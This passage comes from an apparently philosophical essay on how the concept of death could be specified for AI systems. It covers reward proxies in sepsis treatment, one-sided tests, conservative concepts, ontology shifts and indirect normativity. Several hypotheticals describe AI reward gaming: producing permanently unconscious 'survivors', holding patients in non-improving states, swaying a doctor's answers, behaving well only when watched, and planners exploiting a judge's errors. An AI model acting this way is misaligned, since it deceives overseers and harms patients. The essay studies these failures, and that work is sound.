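One person can also be divided about whether someone is dead. In an interview published in *Death, treatment decisions and the permanent vegetative state*, a man called Brian says that his brother Aaron is "already dead", and immediately afterwards that he isn't dead, because his heart pumps. He also says that he would be heartbroken if Aaron died. These statements make more sense if Brian is using one word for two concepts, which is roughly McMahan's view, than if he is contradicting himself. Forcing him to answer yes or no would lose what he was trying to explain.

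Whether such survey findings bear on the meaning of "dead" depends on which account of practice is right. If the word refers to a natural condition that science can discover, surveying people about death is no more informative than asking eighteenth-century sailors whether whales are fish. If practice decides the borderline cases, people's opinions matter more, but survey answers are only a small part of a practice that also includes laws, training and decades-long arguments. In either case, surveys can refute a philosopher's claim about what everybody means by the word.

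Surveys may also measure something other than what people take death to be. Neiders and Dranseika (2020), in *Minds, brains, and hearts*, asked participants which criterion doctors should use. Most chose one of the three familiar criteria, but they did not agree on which. They also tended to prefer less restrictive criteria for their own deaths than for those of their closest relatives. Whether a body is dead can't depend on whose it is, so the participants were probably thinking about when they would want doctors to stop treatment, and about how much harder it would be to let a relative go.

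## Approximate definitions in value specification

People count deaths despite disagreeing about what "dead" means. Road statistics in most countries include only victims who die within 30 days of a crash, a rule statisticians can apply without a theory of personal identity. The 30-day count is a proxy, a measurable quantity that people use in place of the concept they mean. Much practical work on value specification takes the same approach. Engineers choose an approximation whose errors they can tolerate in a particular task instead of continuing to look for the exact concept.

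A definition of death can wrongly count living people as dead or dead people as living, and the task determines which error is worse. If it is disputed whether a patient is dead, a surgeon about to remove her heart should treat her as alive. But a hospital system that is rewarded for each patient it keeps alive should get no reward for her, or it will have a reason to produce more patients in her condition. A definition that is safe for the surgeon can therefore be dangerous for the hospital system.

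### Deaths within a time limit

The 30-day rule misses people who die of their injuries after the first 30 days. Suppose 1,000 people a year die of crash injuries, 30 of them after that deadline, so the official count is 970. If safer roads prevent a tenth of both the early and the late deaths, the count also falls by a tenth, to 873. A comparison of the two years is accurate because the rule misses the same share of deaths in both. But if better intensive care instead postpones another 30 deaths beyond the deadline, the count falls from 970 to 940 even though 1,000 people still die of their injuries. The rule works for statistics partly because hardly anybody tries to lower the count in this way.

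Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding it for good outcomes, so a program that learns from a count of deaths searches for ways to lower that count. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski and colleagues (2018) trained a program called the AI Clinician on hospital records of sepsis, an infection that causes life-threatening organ damage. The program sorts patients into 750 states and recommends one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) every four hours. In training, it gained 100 points if a patient was alive after 90 days and lost 100 if the patient had died.

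This reward is the same for a patient who is permanently unconscious on day 90 as for one who has gone home, and it counts a death on day 91 as survival. These omissions do little harm because the program controls little. It can't order a ventilator, and its designers restricted it to doses that doctors gave fairly often. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explained in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that more than 5% of doctors had made the recommended choice in 513 of the 750 states. The program therefore has few opportunities to produce patients who are dead by one standard and alive by another.

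The 2019 paper was a reply to Jeter and colleagues, who wanted more attention to short-term goals such as avoiding low blood pressure. Komorowski and colleagues agreed that low blood pressure matters, but pointed out that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that treatments which improve blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels can make long-term survival worse. Being alive after 90 days is also a proxy, but it is much closer to what patients want than a blood pressure reading is.

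A reward based on patient deaths still requires a choice of how long to keep counting them. Of the patients in the database used for training, 7.4% died in intensive care, 11.3% died before leaving hospital and 18.9% died within 90 days. A reward that stopped counting when patients left intensive care would therefore miss about three in five of the deaths that the 90-day reward includes. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, nevertheless used the shorter period for the mortality rewards they tested. They argue that a program penalised for a death 60 days after discharge may wrongly learn that stabilising the patient and sending her home was a mistake. The shorter period more closely matches what the program can affect, but it leaves out later deaths that matter to patients.

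A good proxy also doesn't guarantee a good estimate of how many deaths a policy would prevent. Researchers could not let an untested program treat patients, so they estimated its performance from old records, giving weight to patients whose doctors did what the program would have done. Suppose 20 mildly ill patients received no drugs and 19 of them survived, while 80 severely ill patients received drugs and 56 survived. The doctors' survival rate is 75%. A policy of never giving drugs would have an estimated survival rate of 95%, because only the mildly ill patients went without them.

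Jeter and colleagues found that a no-drug policy usually scored higher than the doctors, and suspected that the same bias raised the AI Clinician's score. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the AI Clinician recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave, so it could not be succeeding by leaving people untreated. This answers the crudest version of the objection, but patients whose treatment matched the recommendations may still have been healthier in ways the records don't show.

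They also wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device. Four years later, *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) still noted the lack of concrete evidence that any such model improves outcomes. In 2025 a reinforcement learning study, *Optimal vasopressin initiation in septic shock*, recommended starting the drug vasopressin earlier and more often than doctors usually do. This was associated with lower mortality, but other differences between the patients may explain the association.

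Newer work tends to use survival to check a reward rather than as the reward itself. Xu and colleagues note that a robust patient may survive bad treatment and a very sick one may die despite good treatment, so a program can learn little from the final outcome about which decisions helped. Rewarding stable vital signs along the way gives more information, but they concluded that a program can collect this reward by keeping the patient in "a safe but non-improving state". Their own reward is given only for improvement and shrinks over time, and they check whether the patients whose treatments had high total rewards were the ones who survived.

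This division seems sensible, since a program can't easily exploit a measure that it never receives as a reward. The evidence for it is modest. Their policies scored well on hospital records, but the main score used a reward function generated by another language model, so the results are not estimates of lives saved. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) compares a reward learned from clinical notes with one based only on mortality and two based on physiological measurements. It uses the same learning algorithm for all four, so that only the proxy differs.

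### Tests that certify only one answer

A proxy can be wrong in either direction, but *Nonperson Predicates*, a December 2008 post by Yudkowsky, proposed a test that is allowed to err in only one. He was worried that an AI system might predict people very accurately by simulating them in such detail that the simulations are themselves people. If it created a million simulations and deleted those that predicted badly, it would be killing people in the course of ordinary reasoning.

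A nonperson predicate returns 1 for every person and may return 0 or 1 for anything else. An output of 0 therefore means "Definitely not a person" and 1 means "Don't know", as Yudkowsky (2015) put it in *Nonperson predicate*. The system would run only simulations for which the predicate returns 0.

A test for things that aren't people has the advantage of not requiring a definition of a person. It only has to identify some things that certainly aren't people, such as a table of average bedtimes. But it must identify enough of them to be useful. A rule that cleared only rocks would never make a mistake, but nobody could build an AI system with it. Yudkowsky wrote that he had no test that did better than such trivial examples.

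Medicine has a similar test for death. A decomposing body is dead by every standard in use, so a doctor who certifies death only after decomposition begins will never certify a living patient. The test is useless for transplants because the organs have decomposed too. A one-sided test is valuable only for cases between the obvious and the disputed ones, and extending it to those cases requires some of the knowledge it was meant to make unnecessary.

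Yudkowsky suggested using several predicates and accepting a certificate from any one of them. This works if they never err. If each of 20 predicates wrongly clears one person in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, together they clear about 2% of people. Each additional predicate lets the system do more but also adds a chance of error. Yudkowsky expected the mistakes to be worse than random, because a system that needs accurate predictions has a reason to find the most detailed simulations that pass the test.

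A reader asked why the AI system couldn't work out for itself what a person is. Yudkowsky answered that the system would have to do so without simulating anyone conscious. That reply is fair for this problem, but it doesn't apply to hospital patients, because a system can consider whether a patient is dead without killing her.

Ward's *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* proposes conditions that an AI system must meet to be a person, focusing on agency, self-awareness and theory of mind (the ability to represent what others think). If these conditions are necessary, a system that lacks any of them is not a person, so they provide a test that can rule personhood out but not establish it. Ward finds the evidence about current systems inconclusive, so at present the test would often give no answer. It would also be a mistake to apply the test to humans, because newborns presumably have no theory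 of mind.

### Staying close to the examples

A machine that learns a concept from examples can apply it cautiously even if no one has written a test for it. It can do this by learning a conservative concept, which is a simple rule that accepts as little as possible beyond the confirmed examples. *Conservative concept boundary*, an article on the alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of a teacher who says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 do not. "All odd numbers" fits these answers but also accepts infinitely many numbers that the teacher never mentioned. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" accepts nine numbers, and "primes from 3 to 19" accepts seven. A list of the teacher's four examples accepts only those four, so it cannot be used to recognise a fifth.

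The article applies this to a machine that must make a burrito that is safe to eat. After seeing five burritos and five other objects, the machine might learn a simple rule that does not exclude poison, because none of the examples was poisonous. Showing it a burrito containing botulinum toxin might not teach it to avoid ricin, and showing it one containing ricin might not teach it to avoid radioactive iodine. A conservative learner would reject all three because none of the good burritos contained anything like them, so the teacher would not have to think of every poison.

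The rule has to apply to burritos rather than pictures of them, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a safe one. Arbital extends the idea to plans. A conservative planner would buy ingredients and cook them instead of assembling a burrito with microscopic machines, and it could show any unusual step to a person before taking it. The AI Clinician's restriction to doses that doctors already used is a simple version of this.

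Engineers can penalise false positives more heavily than false negatives in ordinary machine learning, but this doesn't guarantee conservatism. A commenter on the article proposed a penalty 100 times as large. "All odd numbers" makes no mistakes on the teacher's seven examples, so the larger penalty changes nothing. Someone replying to a similar suggestion explained that the examples may be ambiguous in ways the teacher hasn't noticed, and that a penalty can only act on mistakes that somebody has labelled.

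For death, it matters whether the machine learns a conservative concept of "dead" or of "alive". If it learns "dead" conservatively from ordinary corpses, it will not count a ventilated patient without brain function as dead, so a system told to prevent deaths could produce any number of such patients. If it learns "alive" conservatively from people who talk, walk and sleep, it gets no credit for keeping that patient's blood circulating. A conservative concept of "alive" is therefore safer for a system that earns credit for survivors. But some heart pumps move blood continuously, and people who have them go to work without a detectable pulse. If the examples included nobody like them, the machine might not classify them as alive and so might not try to save them.

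Arbital acknowledges that a powerful search might still find a dangerous case inside a conservative boundary. Paul Christiano (2016), an alignment researcher, objected instead that designers need not build in conservatism at all. He distinguished hoping that a machine generalises the word "burrito" as people intended, which he felt hopeless about, from defining a burrito as whatever a particular judging process would accept, given enough time. With a judging process, he argued, any machine that could learn the concept "definitely a burrito" would make definite burritos without being designed to be conservative, because these reliably earn the reward.

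Yudkowsky replied that learning cautiously from examples seems much easier than building an ideal judge, which would have to recognise every poison and resist any attempt to seize control of it. Christiano thought the judge might need to be only modestly more capable than the machine. If it examined 1% of the burritos and used 50 times as much computation on each as the machine had used to make it, judging would take half as much computation as production. He admitted that the biggest open problem for his approach was finding a strategy by which the judge could win.

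His argument is persuasive as long as a good judge exists and the machine can safely learn from its mistakes. The second condition is hard to meet with a poisoned burrito, since a single mistake can kill someone. Death also makes the first condition doubtful. Fifty times as much computation helps a judge find a hidden toxin, but it may not help when two doctors agree about everything in the patient's body and disagree about whether she is dead.

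### When the terms of a definition disappear

Conservative concepts depend on the machine continuing to describe the world in the same terms. A physician who believed that living bodies contain a vital force could define death as the moment the force leaves. Modern physiology contains no such force, so the definition no longer picks out any moment. This is an ontology shift, in which a better model of the world lacks terms that a definition relies on. Soares and Fallenstein's diamond-maximising machine faces the same difficulty when it stops treating atoms as basic.

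Stuart Armstrong, founder of Aligned AI, calls the breakdown of the old terms "model splintering" and the work of carrying a concept over to the new model "concept extrapolation". In Daniel Filan's interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he points out that the number of successors varies. Energy in Newton's physics has one clear successor in relativity. The everyday concept of temperature has at least two, a physical quantity and the sensation of feeling hot or cold. The ancient elements of air and fire have no real successor. The vital force also seems to have no real successor, but death looks more like temperature, with the end of the organism and the end of consciousness as its successors.

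Armstrong's toy formalism begins with a list of features and a probability for each combination of their values. For a gas, the features might be pressure, volume and temperature, and the ideal gas law makes some combinations likely and others not. A better model describes atoms bouncing around. To compare the models, one needs a translation t that turns each description g of the atoms into a description f in the old terms. If Q gives the old probabilities and R the new ones, the new model is a pure refinement when, for every f,

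Q(f) = the sum of R(g) over all g for which t(g) = f

If the old model has not splintered, the new model adds detail but makes the same predictions about the old features. If the predictions differ, the old model contained errors, and the size of the difference measures how far it has splintered. Real gases contain different kinds of atoms and depart slightly from the ideal gas law, so the ideal gas model splinters a little.

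The same comparison is possible for death. Suppose a hospital's old model has two features, whether blood is circulating and whether the brain is working. In this model, both are present in 99% of patients and both are absent in 1%. After ventilators arrive, both are present in 99%, both are absent in 0.9%, and circulation continues without brain function in 0.1%. A standard measure of the difference, half the total change in the probabilities, is 0.001. The formalism correctly detects that something impossible in the old model now happens. But the number is tiny, even though it covers every patient whose status people dispute, because it measures how common the change is, not how much people care about it.

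Armstrong says that the formalism may be too general and that he doesn't know whether it is useful for anything besides thinking. He considers its practical use a question for experiments. His company published a test in which a system learns from pictures of smiling people marked "happy" and unsmiling people marked "sad". The system then receives pictures in which the face and the word disagree, and should produce more than one interpretation of the original labels.

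An even simpler task shows where the candidates come from. Each picture has one digit above another, and the training pictures show either two zeros or two ones. People immediately see that the label could refer to the top digit or the bottom one, but it could also refer to the upper left curve of a digit or to hundreds of other details. If the system then sees unlabelled pictures with a zero above a one, the top and bottom digits become the useful candidates. If it sees digits whose left and right halves don't match, the halves become useful instead. The unlabelled pictures show which features can vary independently.

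This could help define death. A system that had learned from death certificates of 1940 could read modern hospital records, detect that circulation can continue after brain function stops, and ask which of the two the certificates had used to define death. Somebody would still have to know the answer, as with the questioning system that Soares and Fallenstein suggested.

Filan worried that almost anything new could be a reason for a concept to change. For example, a person who wants a high bank balance might want it high only until the Bitcoin blockchain (a public record of transactions that keeps growing) reaches a certain length, and low afterwards. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore reversals for which there is no evidence, just as scientists do. That is reasonable, but he also accepts that human judgement determines that the blockchain is irrelevant to most questions and that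 a change in whether people are conscious is extremely relevant.

### Acting on several definitions at once

A system that has produced several candidate definitions of death may have to act before anyone has chosen one. Suppose it has 100 patients. Under plan A, 90 remain alive and conscious and 10 die by every standard. Under plan B, machines keep all 100 bodies functioning, including their brainstems, but none of the patients will ever be conscious again. Plan B has 100 survivors by the circulatory and whole-brain standards and none by the higher-brain standard.

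One way to decide is to weight each standard by how likely it is to be right and choose the plan with the higher expected score. If the higher-brain standard has weight w, plan B's expected score is 100(1 − w) and plan A's is 90 whatever w is, so plan B is chosen whenever w is below 0.1. A designer who used this method and was 95% confident that consciousness isn't required for life would build a system that permanently removes consciousness from 90 people to keep 10 more bodies alive. Most people would probably regard this as a catastrophe, including many who accept the whole-brain standard, because they can think that an unconscious patient is alive without thinking that her life is as good for her as a conscious one. The expected score counts only survivors, so it omits how good their lives are for them.

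A worst-case rule instead judges each plan by its lowest score on any standard. Plan A's lowest score is 90 and plan B's is 0, so A ranks higher under this rule. A third plan, C, keeps 89 patients conscious and the other 11 alive without consciousness.

| Plan | Circulatory | Whole-brain | Higher-brain | Expected score if w = 0.05 | Worst case | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
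| B | 100 | 100 | 0 | 95 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 89 | 99.5 | 89 | 96 |

The worst-case rule ranks A above C because 90 is more than 89. Choosing A results in one more conscious patient, but 10 people die who would have been alive on both other standards. The ranking would be the same even if the designer gave the higher-brain standard a weight of 0.001, because the rule ignores weights.

The results of the worst-case rule depend heavily on which definitions are on the list. Suppose the list includes a definition that counts people as alive only if they can return to full health. One treatment cures 40 patients and the other 60 die. A second treatment cures 39 and leaves 61 conscious but disabled. The rule chooses the first treatment because it leaves 40 people alive under this definition and the second leaves 39. As a result, 60 people die who would have survived under the second treatment.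 Someone therefore has to exclude bad definitions before applying the rule, which requires much of the judgement that the rule was supposed to replace.

Armstrong suggests combining candidate definitions with diminishing returns, for instance by adding the logarithms of their scores. With equal weights, this ranks plans in the same order as the geometric mean in the last column, with C first and B last, which seems the best ranking. But the method penalizes a fall from two conscious patients to one as much as a fall from 100 to 50, and a zero from one definition can still rule out a plan. Armstrong calls the combination a placeholder rather than a full method, and says that it fails when one candidate rewards exactly what another penalizes.

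A system could also decline to rank some plans. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, recommends that systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives use a partial order, in which one outcome can be better than another, equal to it or not comparable with it. If a plan counts as better only when it ranks higher on at least one standard and lower on none, C is better than B, but neither is comparable with A. The system could then ask a person, choose at random, or look for a plan that is better on every standard. It could also do nothing, though in a hospital that is also a decision that may kill people. Eckersley accepts that none of these options is ideal.

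He also proves that a system sometimes can't confine its doubt to a single awkward comparison. Suppose it lets the three standards vote on these plans:

| Plan | Circulatory | Whole-brain | Higher-brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | 60 | 50 |
| Y | 90 | 80 | 40 |
| Z | 85 | 70 | 60 |

X beats Y on two standards, Y beats Z on two, and Z beats X on two, so the comparisons form a cycle. Eckersley shows that at least two comparisons in any such cycle must be uncertain. If only the one between Z and X were uncertain, X would still be better than Y and Y better than Z. X would then be better than Z, so that comparison wouldn't be uncertain after all. Eckersley's examples concern the value of different populations, but the proof applies to any ranking with this structure.

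Another possibility is to avoid creating cases on which the definitions disagree. Armstrong mentions this when discussing human rights, which would be harder to apply if Neanderthals were still alive in large numbers. Designers could order a hospital system never to put a patient into a state that counts as death by some standards but not others. This order would rule out plan B. Taken literally, it would also rule out plan C and might stop the system from putting an injured woman on a ventilator, since she could wake up or remain permanently unconscious.

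### What a proof of safety covers

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a written requirement. To verify an AI system's effects on patients, someone must supply a model of how patients respond to treatment and a specification of what must or must not happen to them. A proof then covers every course of events the model allows, whereas testing covers only the cases tried.

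*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies verification to a policy for treating sepsis. Once the policy fixes the action in each state, the model of the patient becomes a Markov chain, which gives the probability of moving from each state to every other. Software can then calculate the chain's properties exactly. These calculations, combined with methods for explaining the policy's choices, showed that the policy relied mainly on earlier doses instead of the patient's changing condition. Standard evaluation had not exposed this weakness, so the work is useful even to someone who doubts that harm can be defined exactly.

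Suppose that, in a simple Markov chain model of a treatment policy, a patient in intensive care has a 10% chance each day of dying there, a 30% chance of leaving alive and a 60% chance of staying another day. The probability p that she dies in intensive care satisfies p = 0.1 + 0.6p, so p is exactly 0.25. The policy therefore meets a specification that limits this probability to 0.3. But suppose that 8% of patients who leave alive die within 90 days of admission. The probability of death within 90 days is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.08 = 0.31, so the policy fails if the same limit applies to deaths within 90 days. Both calculations are correct, but they do not show which specification to choose.

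Errors in the model also affect the proof's result. If researchers estimated the 10% from records of patients healthier than those the system will treat, the answer of 0.25 is exact for the patients in the records but may be wrong for the patients the system will treat. Researchers can correct this kind of error with better data, but they can't use that data to discover that "circulation has stopped" was the wrong condition to specify.

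Verification works best where people can state a requirement in terms that the system already measures. For example, an engineer might prove that a ventilator never exceeds a certain pressure. This limit rules out a known way of injuring lungs, and engineers can check it without defining death. It is a deliberately cautious proxy for harm, since slightly exceeding it might hurt no one, and staying below it doesn't guarantee that a patient will live.

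A broad requirement such as "no patient dies" is different. In the earlier example of machines that keep blood circulating in 1,000 bodies, a proof that nobody dies by the circulatory standard would be valid. The proof might even make the outcome worse if the hospital relied on it and stopped checking what the machines were doing.

Engineers could try to prove that a system meets a limit under every candidate standard, for instance that no more than 10 of the 100 patients die by any of them. Plan A would pass, plan B would fail, and plan C would fail by one patient, so the approach has the same drawback as the worst-case rule. It also requires a model that can express all three standards. Models of hospital patients can easily include blood pressure and breathing, but the higher-brain standard needs a variable for the capacity for consciousness. If engineers used brain activity or responsiveness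 instead, the proof would apply only to that measurement, and a fully conscious but completely paralysed patient could fail a test of responsiveness.

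## Meaning taken from language and human judgement

An engineer who uses responsiveness as a proxy for consciousness has decided, perhaps without noticing, that a conscious patient who can't respond counts as unconscious. She could avoid such decisions by telling the machine that a death is whatever people would call a death after careful reflection. This is indirect specification, which defines a concept by what some person or procedure would judge, without stating its content.

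Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* defines a person's values in this way. The value of a possible world is how good the person would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection". A definition of death in the same form would be

Dead(x) = 1 if J, given a full description of x and enough time to reflect, would answer "dead", and 0 otherwise

Here x is a patient and J is the judge. Whoever writes the definition doesn't have to choose between circulation and consciousness as the test for death, or foresee synthetic blood, because J can consider such cases when they arise.

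Reflection should also remove some mistakes. According to Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, people may change their minds if they get more information, more time to consider arguments, or better knowledge of themselves. Someone who wants to outlaw green shoes might drop the idea if a printout of his emotions showed him how bitter he was towards people who wear them. A transplant surgeon might discover from such a printout that she calls donors dead mainly because she is worried about her waiting list.

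### "Ask", "me" and "say yes"

Yudkowsky considered a simple version of this idea in 2008. If a machine isn't sure whether a paperclip-shaped molecule is a paperclip, it could ask its teacher and see whether he says yes. Yudkowsky's only reply was a hint to look at the words "ask", "me" and "say yes".

Suppose a hospital AI system is rewarded for each patient Dr Lopez says is alive. It can describe the same woman to her as "a warm patient with a steady heartbeat" or "a body on a ventilator with no brain function", and both descriptions may be true. It can ask at four in the morning, or ask fifty times and keep the answer it prefers. Her "yes" is recorded as a sound or a ticked box, which the system can produce without her if it controls the microphone or the form. A rule against cheating would have to define which of these actions count as cheating.

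It is hard to define "me" for a machine. One of Yudkowsky's readers imagined identifying himself by his DNA, some rough brain scans and records of his daily life. A rival superintelligence could then simulate vast numbers of beings who fit that description but care only about sorting pebbles into correct heaps, and the machine would defer to them. A stroke is a more realistic case. If Dr Lopez has one, the system must decide whether the woman who now answers is still Dr Lopez, even though it was supposed to ask her that kind of question.

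This matters little for a system that gains nothing from a particular answer. Hospitals ask doctors every day whether patients are dead, without defining "ask". The three words need exact definitions only when the system searches for ways to get the answer that benefits it.

### A judge inside a formula

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to specify the judging process so exactly that no such words were left. ("Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying goals indirectly.) *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023), a blog post that criticises the proposal, describes its two main ingredients as a mathematical model of a single human brain and a simulated environment in which that brain spends centuries thinking about what is good. The machine's goal is whatever utility function (a rule that scores every outcome) the brain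 comes up with.

Nobody would have to run the simulation. The blog post compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰". That limit has about 4 × 10²⁹ digits, so nobody will count the primes below it, but the phrase still defines exactly one number. The machine would have to estimate what the simulated person would conclude, just as a mathematician can estimate how many primes there are.

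The construction replaces "ask" with a fixed input, "me" with a fixed program and "say yes" with the program's output. Its main advantage is that the machine can't bribe, drug or mislead the judge, since the answer is a mathematical fact. One critic suspected that the machine might still influence the answer. If the simulated person thinks about which machines will use her answer and predicts their behavior, a machine might gain by being the kind that leads her to choose an easy goal. She can prevent this by ignoring such machines, but the proposal's safety then depends on her doing so.

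The proposal still leaves many choices to its designers. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* gives the example of hunger. Designers might leave it out of the model because hungry people are less charitable and think less clearly, or include it because people's sympathy for others probably depends on being able to suffer themselves. They also have to choose whose brain to use and how long to run it. The blog post concludes that the proposal merely replaces the question "what is right and wrong?" with "how long do we run the simulation?", about which nobody has useful intuitions.

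These choices seem especially important when the concept is death. A simulated judge who never falls ill, never ages and has outlived everyone she knew might come to think about death very differently from any hospital patient. If she favours the whole-brain standard after 100 years, the higher-brain standard after 200, and the whole-brain standard again after 300, then the definition of death depends on when the designers stop the simulation.

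A defender can reply that these choices may not matter. In the model of a cell, many choices of living states gave the same dead set, and many brains, given long enough, might reach the same view of death. The blog post describes this as possible but too uncertain to rely on when the future is at stake. I agree, because the only way to check would be to run many such simulations, and part of the proposal's appeal was that nobody had to run one.

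Christiano described the proposal as, to his knowledge, the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions. He never presented it as an adequate solution, and he later worried that a machine might not be able to reason about such an abstract definition and that hypothetical people in very unfamiliar circumstances might reach bad conclusions. He came to prefer definitions that rely on people in the real world, whose AI systems protect them while they decide what they want.

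Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, wrote out the mathematics of a related plan that identifies a piece of data instead of a brain. A user stores a question on a computer and later stores an answer. The machine's goal then depends on what the answer would have been if the stored question had been different. *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*, a statement by the group behind the plan, argues that this target is easier to specify than diamond, the goal that Soares and Fallenstein had chosen for its simplicity. The machine has to find a particular string of data in its model of the world and work out how a human affected it, but it doesn't have to find carbon atoms.

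That is plausible, since a long string of bits is easier to recognise exactly than almost anything else in the world. But the outcome depends entirely on the user's answers. The group accepts that if the user wanted as many diamonds as possible, the machine would make diamonds. Likewise, if she mistakenly thought that everyone in a coma was dead, the machine would treat them as dead unless the process gave her a chance to correct the mistake.

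### Learning "dead" from use

Language models seem to make much of this construction unnecessary. If a user describes a patient in English and asks whether the patient is dead, the model will usually give a sensible answer, even though no programmer defined "dead" for it.

A language model starts with billions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts them so that the model gives a higher probability to the actual next word (or part of a word) in a text. The model can better predict what follows "the doctor pronounced him dead" if it represents that a relative may cry, that a certificate will follow and that the man won't speak again, and if it distinguishes this use of "dead" from dead batteries and dead languages. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings, so that it follows instructions instead of just continuing the text.

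This seems to answer the argument that no finite set of rules can capture a practice. A trained model is a finite list of numbers, and a computer can apply it to any description without further human judgement. If the developers fix the numbers, the wording of the question and the way of choosing an answer, the model counts as a formal specification of "dead" in the sense used so far, though an extremely long one that nobody can read.

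But a model doesn't remove the doubt, raised in the argument from practice, that anyone could write a definition and know it to be correct for new cases. The people who trained the model can confirm that it uses the word as they do for an ordinary corpse, but doctors might disagree about the patient whose pump circulates synthetic fluid. The model will produce an answer anyway, unless its developers have trained it to abstain as Carnap's robot does.

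Quine describes a similar difficulty in his best-known example, in which a linguist sees a rabbit run past and hears a native speaker say "gavagai". The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached rabbit part" or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, and pointing at more rabbits won't show which is meant. Rane and colleagues use this example to argue that two speakers can use a word in the same way without having the same concept. They think people can still communicate because their words are tied to similar experiences. One person may picture a red apple and another a green one, but both have held and eaten apples.

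*Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) treats the same point as a question of how much information a speaker must send. A few examples are enough to teach someone what an avocado is, because teacher and learner live in the same world and already sort it in similar ways. Explaining "horse" to people who have never seen anything like one takes much longer. On this account, communicating "dead" should take little information for ordinary corpses and much more for patients unlike any that people have met. A model trained on existing text has the same gap in its experience as the people who wrote it.

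The earlier comparisons of models with people fit this expectation, since models judged wide differences in typicality more reliably than narrow ones. No published study seems to test language models systematically on borderline cases of death or personal identity, so estimates of their competence there are mostly guesses based on how they do on other categories.

Such a study would be hard to score. Suppose researchers gave a model Nair-Collins and Gerend's stories, in which the surgeon's behaviour affected whether people thought the patient was already dead. If the model's answers shifted in the same way, it would have learned how people use the word "dead", and possibly also their mistake. If its answers didn't change with the surgeon's behaviour, it would have departed from ordinary usage, and might be right to. The researchers couldn't call either result a success without first deciding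 whether the human participants had made a mistake.

### The dispute over what language models changed

People have disagreed since 2023 about whether this kind of learning resolves the older worry about specifying values. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute should conclude from OpenAI's GPT-4 that alignment is easier than they had thought.

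In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother, who is trapped in a burning building, to be farther from its centre, and a genie throws her out. In a 2017 talk, Soares used the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse orders a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. GPT-4, by contrast, generally did what people meant, even when their words were incomplete, and gave reasonable answers to ethical questions.

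Barnett argues that GPT-4 comes close to solving the problem of building a function that people can consult to find out how good an outcome is, with judgements about as good as an average person's. He says the institute had treated this as a difficult problem, separate from getting a system to understand human values. An obvious objection is that Yudkowsky and his colleagues always expected advanced systems to understand those values, and doubted only that the systems would care about them. Barnett agrees that they expected understanding, but replies that a system that understands values might still lie or say nothing when people consult it.

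He has good textual evidence. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In the 2017 talk, Soares said the critical work lay mostly in designing a process for learning values and in making sure the system really pursued the result, which sound like two problems.

Soares has said that most of the difficulty lies in directing a powerful system at any goal at all, rather than in choosing the goal. He remembers people in the earlier discussions taking it for granted that a system could read Wikipedia, watch some humans and learn what they value. Yudkowsky added a disclaimer to the story about the burning building, and he later read the story as being only about how much information a full description of human values would take. Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI systems would become so good at language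 before they matched humans at science in general.

Soares and Fallenstein's agenda supports part of each side's account. It separated the problem of stating people's intentions from the problem of getting a system to act on them. Its main recommendation was to learn values from data, which is roughly how language models came to answer ethical questions. GPT-4 was evidence against the expectation that following this recommendation would be very hard, or possible only very late, but it didn't refute the recommendation itself.

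It matters a lot how late in AI development machines come to understand human concepts. In 2010 Yudkowsky approved of a reader's remark that controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. If that had been true, the first machine able to explain what people mean by "death" would already have been too dangerous to consult. A machine that can explain it long before AI becomes that dangerous gives developers something to consult while they can still correct their mistakes. This seems to me the most important thing Barnett got right, though he presents it only as a guess about why the earlier writers were pessimistic.

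His standard of success is less helpful for death than for burning buildings. Everyone agrees about what should happen to the mother, so a model as good as an average person will get it right. But an average person has no settled view about whether a donor is dead once a pump has restarted their circulation, so a model that matched average human judgement perfectly would not settle the question either.

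### Knowing, caring and searching

A system can learn what people mean by "death" without acquiring any tendency to prevent it. Barnett's critics argue that this is because nothing in the world corrects a system's preferences in the same way that it corrects false beliefs. If a model predicts that a dead man will speak, for example, the prediction will be wrong and training will correct the error.

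Developers correct models' behaviour by rewarding them for doing what users intended. But a system whose goal is to prevent deaths would behave the same as one whose goal is to win its trainers' approval whenever the trainers can see what happens. Ordinary good behaviour is therefore some evidence that a system has the intended goal, but weaker evidence of how it would act when nobody is watching.

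Developers could try to avoid the question of motives in Barnett's proposal by using a model only as a judge and having a separate planner search for plans that the judge rates highly. The judge's mistakes then matter more as the planner searches harder. Suppose the judge rates 999 plans in every 1,000 correctly and ranks the remaining one, a disastrous plan, above all the good ones. A planner that takes the first plan it generates has a 0.1% chance of disaster. A planner that generates 10,000 plans independently and takes the best-rated one avoids disaster only if all 10,000 ratings are correct, which has a probability of 0.999 to the power 10,000, or about 1 in 22,000.

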